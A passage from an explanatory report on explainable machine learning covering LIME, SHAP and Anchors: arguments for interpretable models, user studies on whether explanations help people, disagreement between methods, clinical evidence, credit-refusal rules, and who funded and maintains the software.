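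A sufficient reason supports a narrower claim. If steady income and savings are sufficient for an approval, changing the applicant's gender in the file can't reverse it. But savings may reflect past differences in pay between men and women, and analyzing the model alone can't show whether using them is fair.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, Rudin reasoned, it could replace the black box. Otherwise it is wrong for some inputs, as TREPAN's trees were, and the user may not know which.

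Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful features. In one example, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Defendants can check these rules for errors, which they can't do with COMPAS because its formula is secret.

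Such cases are to be expected when many different models fit the data about equally well, because there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Having many good models also makes rankings of correlated features unstable. Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least that anyone selling a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

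The argument about wrong explanations is strongest against surrogates such as TREPAN and LIME, which imitate the model. A sufficient reason is correct for every input it covers. It doesn't cover other inputs, so it can be incomplete without being wrong. However, this answer to the argument holds only for models small enough for a solver to analyse.

Readable models can also need explaining. Suppose the lender uses a decision tree that checks steady income, then savings, then a guarantor. It approves an applicant who has steady income, no savings and a guarantor. Someone reading her path through the tree might think that her lack of savings helped, but steady income and a guarantor are enough for approval whether or not she has savings.

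In other cases, choosing a readable model is not an option. Moshkovitz and colleagues made this point about large language models. Similarly, an auditor or a rejected loan applicant has to deal with whatever model the lender uses.

Whether readable models are less accurate seems to depend on the kind of model and data. Decision trees trained directly on the data were less accurate than neural networks on all four of Craven and Shavlik's 1996 tasks, but newer readable models do better. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2024) compared seven types of additive model, which sum a separate curve for each feature, with seven standard methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who checked SHAP and LIME against a readable model, attribute the accuracy reported for survey-based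 heart screening to leaked information about the outcome, not to the type of model.

A readable model may still not match a black box on a particular lender's data. The lender can find out by training both and comparing them on later applicants, which is much easier than proving that an explanation of the black box is right.

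## Whether the explanations help people

An explanation can help people work with a model even if it proves little about the model. Experiments have measured this in four main ways. Some test whether people can predict the model's output for new inputs, some whether they can find a fault in the model or its data, and some whether they make better decisions with the model's advice. Others ask people how confident they feel.

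Good results on one of these measures may not carry over to another. Suppose a loan officer learns from explanations that the lender's model approves almost everyone with a steady income. She can then predict its output well, but to make better decisions than the model, she would need to know which of those applicants will fail to repay. To find a fault in the model, she also has to know what it should rely on. And a clear chart can make her more confident in a prediction even when it is wrong.

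### Predicting what the model will do

In the 2018 test of Anchors, students could skip any question they were unsure about, which made it hard to compare anchors with LIME. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made people answer every question. They tested 32 students, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 answers. All the students had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000.

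Each test had two tasks. In the first, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the second task, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong about half of the inputs, so a student couldn't do well just by knowing the right answer.

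Before the explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census data. The table shows the change in percentage points after the explanations, with the margin of error at 95% confidence:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Step-by-step edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
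| A similar known case | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| All four together | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on the census data produced a clear gain. Even if no explanation had any effect, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one of the ten comparisons looking this strong. The margins of error are also wide enough to hide real benefits. For anchors on the census data, the true change could range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14.

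One of the altered reviews shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. The anchor for the original was "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the altered version. LIME listed all three replaced words but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a constant of 0.91, so a reader would expect the prediction to stay positive. After seeing the explanations, people gave only 7 right answers out of 13.

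The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct answers. For the reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A small link is still possible, but asking people to rate explanations can't replace testing what they can do with them.

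### Finding problems in the data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for problems in a model of census incomes. Five of them had SHAP plots of a model made of boosted trees. The other six had plots of a generalized additive model (GAM), a type of readable model. Kaur and colleagues had planted several of the problems themselves, and they asked questions that pointed towards each one:

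| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, which may be out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

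On average, each person found about 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. The two problems that most people found, old data and too few examples, were ones an experienced data scientist might raise without looking at a plot. The participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user checked the ages with a separate statistical test and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" Both results came from the same altered data, so comparing them couldn't reveal the problem. Another SHAP user didn't fully understand what SHAP values were but trusted them partly because the tool was popular.

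Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready to deploy. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half misunderstood them completely. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP.

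These results are good evidence that people misread the charts, but weaker evidence that the charts cause over-trust. Everyone in both studies saw explanations, so the participants might have been just as willing to deploy the model if they had not seen any. More experienced participants were more cautious, and those who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings.

### When two methods disagree

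Data scientists often use several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 21 of them had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the numbers, because LIME's weights and SHAP's attributions are on different scales. They were concerned when the methods differed on which features ranked highest, the order of those features, or their signs.

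Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. For example, suppose two methods give these top three features for a loan decision:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (+) |
| 2 | Savings (+) | Late payments (−) |
| 3 | Late payments (−) | Savings (−) |

Both methods list the same three features, but only income has the same rank in both lists, so their rank agreement is 1/3. Income and late payments have the same sign in both, so their sign agreement is 2/3.

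Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. On a neural network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On a network trained on the COMPAS criminal records, the methods agreed more on which five features mattered most. But the data have only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. Still, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The researchers had increased the number of samples until each explanation stabilized, so random sampling was not the main cause of the disagreement.

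LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, sharing 95% of their top patches and giving 85% of the top patches the same rank. Using more than 50 altered copies hardly changed the explanations, so the photographs probably had few patches, which leaves less room for disagreement.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it. They chose gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, in only 7.0%. Their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and whether the explanation matched their intuition (32%).

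People who choose between explanations by intuition may miss a classifier's faults. Someone who expects a newsgroup classifier to rely on religious words might reject an explanation that lists "Posting", even though that explanation would reveal the problem.

In a study by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people said they had met conflicting explanations in their day-to-day work. Twelve of them (86%) described either an arbitrary rule for choosing between the explanations or no way to choose. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model.

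*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This would make it easier to choose a method, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Nor does disagreement always mean that one method is wrong, because LIME and SHAP can measure different things about the same prediction. A user who knows what she wants to learn about a prediction can choose the method that measures it, rather than the most popular one.

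### Decisions with and without an explanation

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, one has to compare people who get a prediction and an explanation with people who get only the prediction. A comparison with people who have no AI at all mostly measures the value of the prediction. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks and made both comparisons. The results are standardised differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores:

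| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Prediction alone, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Prediction alone, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, an effect size of 0.52 would be a gain of about five points, and 0.09 a gain of just under one. The best studies found an even smaller gain, possibly zero.

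Feature attributions, the group that includes LIME and SHAP, had an average effect of 0.11 compared with the prediction alone. Haag put anchors in the same group as counterfactuals, which show how to change the input to get a different prediction. That group had an average effect of −0.02, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21. The differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant, so these results don't show that attributions are better than anchors.

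An average effect near zero can include real successes and failures. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts and found that all three types of explanation reliably made people more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) suggests that explanations might help specialists in particular because specialists can compare an explanation with what they know about the subject and overrule the AI when the two don't fit.

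Explanations can also make people follow wrong advice. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on predicting people's incomes, in which feature-based explanations tended to make participants rely more on the AI when it was wrong. A list of plausible reasons could mislead a loan officer in the same way, by making a wrong refusal look justified.

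Other experiments found more confidence or reliance but no improvement in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy to 49.8%. The explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. They knew the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time. If it did as well on these questions, they would have scored higher by accepting every prediction.

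*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model rather than produced by SHAP or LIME. The explanations made people rely on the AI more but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to judge it without an explanation.

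In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and their findings were more favourable. People's gains over working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI, and the gains were measured against people working alone, not against the AI's answer alone. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, such as those lenders often use, so it is weak evidence about SHAP or LIME.

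### Doctors' trust and doctors' decisions

Much of the medical evidence is about trust. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report made with SHAP and a language model increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier, but the survey didn't measure their diagnoses. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians rated SHAP explanations well, but warns that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

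People can also agree more often with advice they say they trust less. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared AI advice with the Centor score, a standard rule for assessing sore throats. Clinicians said they trusted the AI's advice with feature contributions less than the Centor score, but they were more likely to agree with the AI.

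The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found 34 studies that measured effects on clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change, including one in which emergency physicians did not alter their diagnoses. These results look more favourable than Haag's average, but most of the studies compared clinicians' performance before and after they received help. Such a comparison can't separate the effects of the AI's prediction and its explanation when clinicians see both together. In one study, neurosurgical diagnosis improved from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI help that included an explanation, but some or all of the gain may be due to the prediction.

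In medicine, explanations most need to help doctors reject bad advice. According to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), clinicians did substantially worse when the AI gave an incorrect recommendation, and they often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

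### Charts that people cannot read

Some readers have trouble understanding SHAP charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular staff liked the bars and colours, but one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Most found the chart intuitive after a brief explanation.

People who read Urdu, Arabic, Persian or Hebrew may not be able to read the labels on standard SHAP and LIME charts. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) found that the charts put the letters of these right-to-left languages in the wrong order. In Urdu, Arabic and Persian, the charts also break the joins between letters. They ran text-recognition software on 200 words per language and measured the character error rate, the number of corrections needed per character. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, so the software could recover almost none of the original text.

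The attributions are still correct, because the fault is in Matplotlib, the plotting software that draws the labels. A Matplotlib version released in mid-2026 fixed the default charts for Arabic and Persian, but it reverses the text, without an error message, for anyone who still uses a common workaround. Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the labels correctly with both the old and new versions, though the bars still run from left to right.

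### What to do with one explanation

An explanation is most useful when it prompts further investigation. A large weight on a feature that should be irrelevant, or that nobody could know at the time of the prediction, may mean that the data contain leaked information about the outcome. For example, a model of loan defaults might rely heavily on the number of calls from a debt collector. Collectors call only after a borrower has fallen behind, so the feature reveals the outcome in old records, while new applicants have no calls. The lender can check when staff record the calls, retrain the model without that feature, and test it on later applicants.

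An explanation that looks sensible is weak evidence that the model is sound. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup training messages. Even if LIME listed the word every time it was present, explaining one random message would reveal it 22% of the time. Explaining ten random messages would reveal it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%, but the reader would still have to recognise it as a problem.

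Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using SHAP to compare patients from different subgroups or to show how risk generally changes with a variable. They also describe a model that predicted fewer complications for patients with asthma, because these patients typically receive more aggressive care. A doctor could notice this from a SHAP chart showing that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk. The chart would not justify giving that patient less care, since the extra care may be why earlier patients with asthma did well.

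## Who funded, published and maintains the methods

The LIME, SHAP and Anchors papers came from open academic research, as people often say, not from companies that sell machine-learning software. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin were all at the University of Washington when they published LIME, and so were Lundberg and Lee when they published SHAP. Singh had moved to the University of California, Irvine, by the time of Anchors. However, companies paid for part of the research, and company employees maintain some of the software that people use today. Lenders had also long used a simple form of the same idea before these papers.

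### Grants and company money

| Method | Public or charitable funding | Company funding |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | US military research awards, DARPA | Chip companies, indirectly |
| SHAP | National Science Foundation, National Institutes of Health, American Cancer Society | None acknowledged |
| Anchors | Office of Naval Research | FICO, Adobe Research |

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute two of LIME's awards to the Office of Naval Research, which had helped fund TREPAN twenty years earlier. One of the award numbers begins with W911NF, a prefix the US Army uses for research contracts, so that money may have come from the Army. TerraSwarm, a research centre in a programme of the Semiconductor Research Corporation, also supported LIME. The corporation is a consortium of chip companies, and the programme's sponsors were its subsidiary MARCO and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some of LIME's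 funding therefore came from industry, but from companies that did not sell explanation software.

Lundberg and Lee acknowledge two research grants and a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation, one grant from the National Institutes of Health, and one from the American Cancer Society. These funders fit the group's work on biology and medicine.

Anchors is the clearest exception, because FICO, the credit-scoring company, and Adobe Research supported it alongside one of LIME's Navy awards. FICO scores appear in the paper's anchors for loans. A company whose scores help decide who gets a loan has an obvious interest in research on explaining such decisions, but nothing in the paper suggests that FICO shaped the method. The paper has the usual disclaimer that its views are not those of the funders.

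The two Washington groups also knew each other's work. The LIME paper, which appeared three months before the workshop paper that connected LIME with the Shapley value, thanks Lundberg for discussions and feedback. Lundberg and Lee in turn thank Ribeiro, Erik Štrumbelj, Avanti Shrikumar and Yair Zick for feedback on SHAP. Between them, the four had worked on four of the six methods that the SHAP paper brings together: LIME, the Ljubljana sampling method, DeepLIFT and Quantitative Input Influence. SHAP was meant to improve on the methods of several of these people, and their feedback doesn't mean they agreed with the paper.

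### Reasons for refusing credit

US law has required lenders since the 1970s to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. Many lenders used scorecards, which award points for each fact about an applicant and add them up. The official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

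Suppose a refused applicant scores 65 points in total:

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | −20 | 30 | −10 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | −10 | 28 | −13 |
| Current debts | 30 | 35 | −5 | 32 | −2 |

The main reason is her payment history if the lender compares her with all applicants, and the length of her credit history if it compares her with those who just passed.

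These differences are exactly the scorecard's SHAP values under marginal removal, with one group or the other as background data. When a model only adds up points, hiding a factor replaces its points with their average over the background data, as in the Linear SHAP formula. The lending rules allowed two choices of background data long before researchers debated which to use for SHAP.

Lundberg and Lee's method parallels credit scoring but probably did not originate there, because they cite nothing on the subject. Their method also covers models in which the factors interact, for which no table of points exists. Under the commentary, a lender may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples. A lender can easily check this similarity for a scorecard, but the check is less clearly defined for a neural network.

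### Papers, code and licences

All three methods came with public code. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, has details on LIME in its entry *Lime* and on Anchors in *Code for "High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" paper*. It has a similar entry for SHAP. The code is hosted on GitHub, where users bookmark projects they like by giving them stars.

| | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
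|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the repository | 15 March 2016 | 22 November 2016 | 2 February 2018 |
| Licence | BSD 2-clause | MIT | BSD 2-clause |
| GitHub stars | 11,879 (May 2025) | 23,160 (January 2025) | 783 (April 2024) |

LIME's repository dates from five months before the conference where Ribeiro and colleagues presented the paper. SHAP's repository dates from the same month as its workshop paper, about a year before the full paper appeared.

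Both licences let anyone use, change and sell the code, as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company can therefore build LIME into a closed-source product without paying for it or publishing its changes. The LIME paper's terms are narrower. Anyone may copy it for personal or classroom use, but republishing it requires permission and possibly a fee.

The LIME and Anchors papers also link to separate code and data for their experiments. A copy of the LIME code on GitHub, *lime experiments*, keeps it as it was when Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the paper. It includes commands for rerunning the tests with simulated users. A reader could also run these tests on reviews of kitchen products, a category missing from the paper. The code needs particular versions of Python and three of its libraries. The copy shows no licence, so it is unclear whether anyone may reuse the code in other projects.

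### Checking and rebuilding the methods

Several of the criticisms of these methods depended on access to the code. Lopardo and colleagues discovered that Anchors treats text differently from how the 2018 paper describes because they could read and run the software. Their GitHub repository, *anchors text theory*, contains a version of Anchors that examines every possible rule and a script that measures how much its answers overlap with those of Ribeiro's package. Garreau and von Luxburg similarly had to analyse LIME's released code to explain how it treats tables. Ecosyste.ms' *build LIME yourself (bLIMEy)* describes notebooks that reproduce experiments from research on LIME-style surrogates.

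Other programmers rewrote the methods from the published descriptions. According to R-bloggers' *Key improvements in shapviz and kernelshap* (2025), the exact version of Kernel SHAP in a package for the statistical language R agrees with the exact explainer in the Python package. Because the two programs were written separately, their agreement makes a coding error in either less likely. It does not show whether marginal removal was the right choice, because both programs could share that choice.

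The KDnuggets article *Explainable AI or Halting Faulty Models ahead of Disaster* (2019) announced anchorj, a Java version of Anchors, also under a BSD licence. Its developers wanted something faster than Ribeiro's code, which they described as a proof of concept. They demonstrated anchorj on Titanic passengers, a kind of example Štrumbelj and Kononenko had also used in 2010.

### How volunteers revived the SHAP package

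Python packages need regular repairs because the libraries they depend on keep changing. After its June 2022 release, the SHAP package had no new release for more than a year. During the gap, a programmer with the username dsgibbons ran a community fork, a separate copy of the code that volunteers could repair.

Version 0.42.0 merged the fork's changes into the main package on 6 July 2023, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Most of the changes were routine maintenance. The volunteers added support for a newer version of Python, fixed failing tests, and replaced calls that NumPy, TensorFlow, XGBoost and other libraries were phasing out. Good First Issue's *dsgibbons/shap* dates the fork's last change to 16 July, ten days after the merge.

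In the March 2024 notes for version 0.45.0, SHAP's maintainers wrote that they were eager to find more maintainers. One of the most active contributors since then, the user CloseChoice, first contributed in October 2023. Version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, included work from 32 first-time contributors. Its largest change, a rewrite of the code that connects Python to SHAP's fast compiled routines, is credited to two people and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot was credited with several smaller changes in the March 2026 release, in which the maintainers also added a policy on AI use to their contributor guidelines.

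The package has continued to change since then, and version 0.54.1 came out in October 2026. The description of *shap 0.51.0*, released earlier that year, still lists Lundberg as the author (Lundberg, 2026), though other people have done most of the recent work.

Some of the repairs changed the explanations themselves. In March 2025, a contributor fixed a fault that gave incorrect SHAP values for tree models when data were missing and the user had a recent version of the scikit-learn library. Version 0.52.0 corrected how the explainer for graphics processors handles missing values in XGBoost models. Previously, the explainer could send a missing value down a different branch of the tree from the one the model would take.

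Since 2019, the software has checked whether SHAP values for trees and neural networks add up to the model's output. Local accuracy makes this easy to test, but the test can't catch an error that moves credit from one feature to another without changing the total. Version 0.52.0 added a message that appears when the software uses only a sample of the user's background data. Different background data can reverse the sign of an attribution, so anyone who publishes SHAP values should give both the package version and the background data.

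### The original LIME and Anchors packages

LIME's original code has changed much less. As of May 2025, its last update was in July 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *lime* entry, from about mid-2025, lists 427 changes by 60 people, with Ribeiro making almost half of the changes. It shows no changes in the preceding year and 124 open issues. The package still had about 217,000 downloads a month, but these include automatic installations, so the number of users is much smaller. Many of those users are probably running LIME with the defaults described earlier, such as splitting numeric features at the quartiles and using a wide kernel.

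Anchors has fewer users and is less actively maintained. When Ecosyste.ms checked its repository in April 2024, the last change was from July 2022. The installable package was last updated in September 2020, according to the *anchor-exp* page on DepScope, a site that rates software packages. DepScope counted 213 downloads a week and gave Anchors 0 points out of 25 for maintenance but full marks for security. The code handles text and tables. Ribeiro offered to add support for images, which feature prominently in the paper, if enough people were interested.

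The slow pace may be partly because the developers moved on to other jobs. Data Skeptic's podcast page *Anchors as Explanations* describes Ribeiro as a researcher at Google DeepMind with an affiliate post at the University of Washington. Lundberg went to Microsoft Research. According to SHAP's page in the Python package index, its algorithms and charts came mainly from Lee's laboratory at Washington and from Microsoft Research. The statement that SHAP arose outside commercial vendors therefore fits the 2017 paper better than the package people now install.

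### What companies built on the code

Companies became involved in SHAP early. The August 2018 release notes credit a contributor whose username ends in "msft", Microsoft's stock-market symbol, with making Kernel SHAP faster and adding support for tables that are mostly zeros. The same person added support for several other kinds of model over the following years. TreeSHAP has fast routines for XGBoost, for Microsoft's LightGBM, and for CatBoost, which the Russian internet company Yandex developed. A company that already uses one of these can add SHAP explanations with a few lines of code.

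Seldon, which sells software for running machine-learning models, built the Anchors explainer in its Alibi package on the open-source code of Ribeiro and colleagues. Unlike Ribeiro's package, Alibi can explain predictions on images, and users can choose how it divides them into patches and what it puts in place of the hidden patches. For text, both packages can replace hidden words with likely ones from a language model such as BERT. Alibi's users can choose to replace them all at once or one at a time, which is slower but lets each new word fit those already filled in.

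Alibi also returns altered inputs that satisfy the rule but get a different prediction. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 may have exceptions in one case out of twenty. A loan officer could look at some of them to see whether they resemble real applicants, which she couldn't learn from the precision alone.

The most active adaptation of LIME may be the one for R. Its developer released it in September 2017 and explained in Data Imaginist's *Announcing lime* (2017) that it was a new version written to suit R rather than a direct translation of the Python code. At first it could not explain images. tidymodels' *lime*, as the project is now called, credits the invention of the method entirely to the original team. The package has an MIT licence. Its entry in the main archive of R software, CRAN's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, lists an address for the maintainer at Posit,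 a company that makes tools for R. R Observatory dates the latest release to 16 October 2026, more than two years after the last recorded change to Ribeiro's own code.
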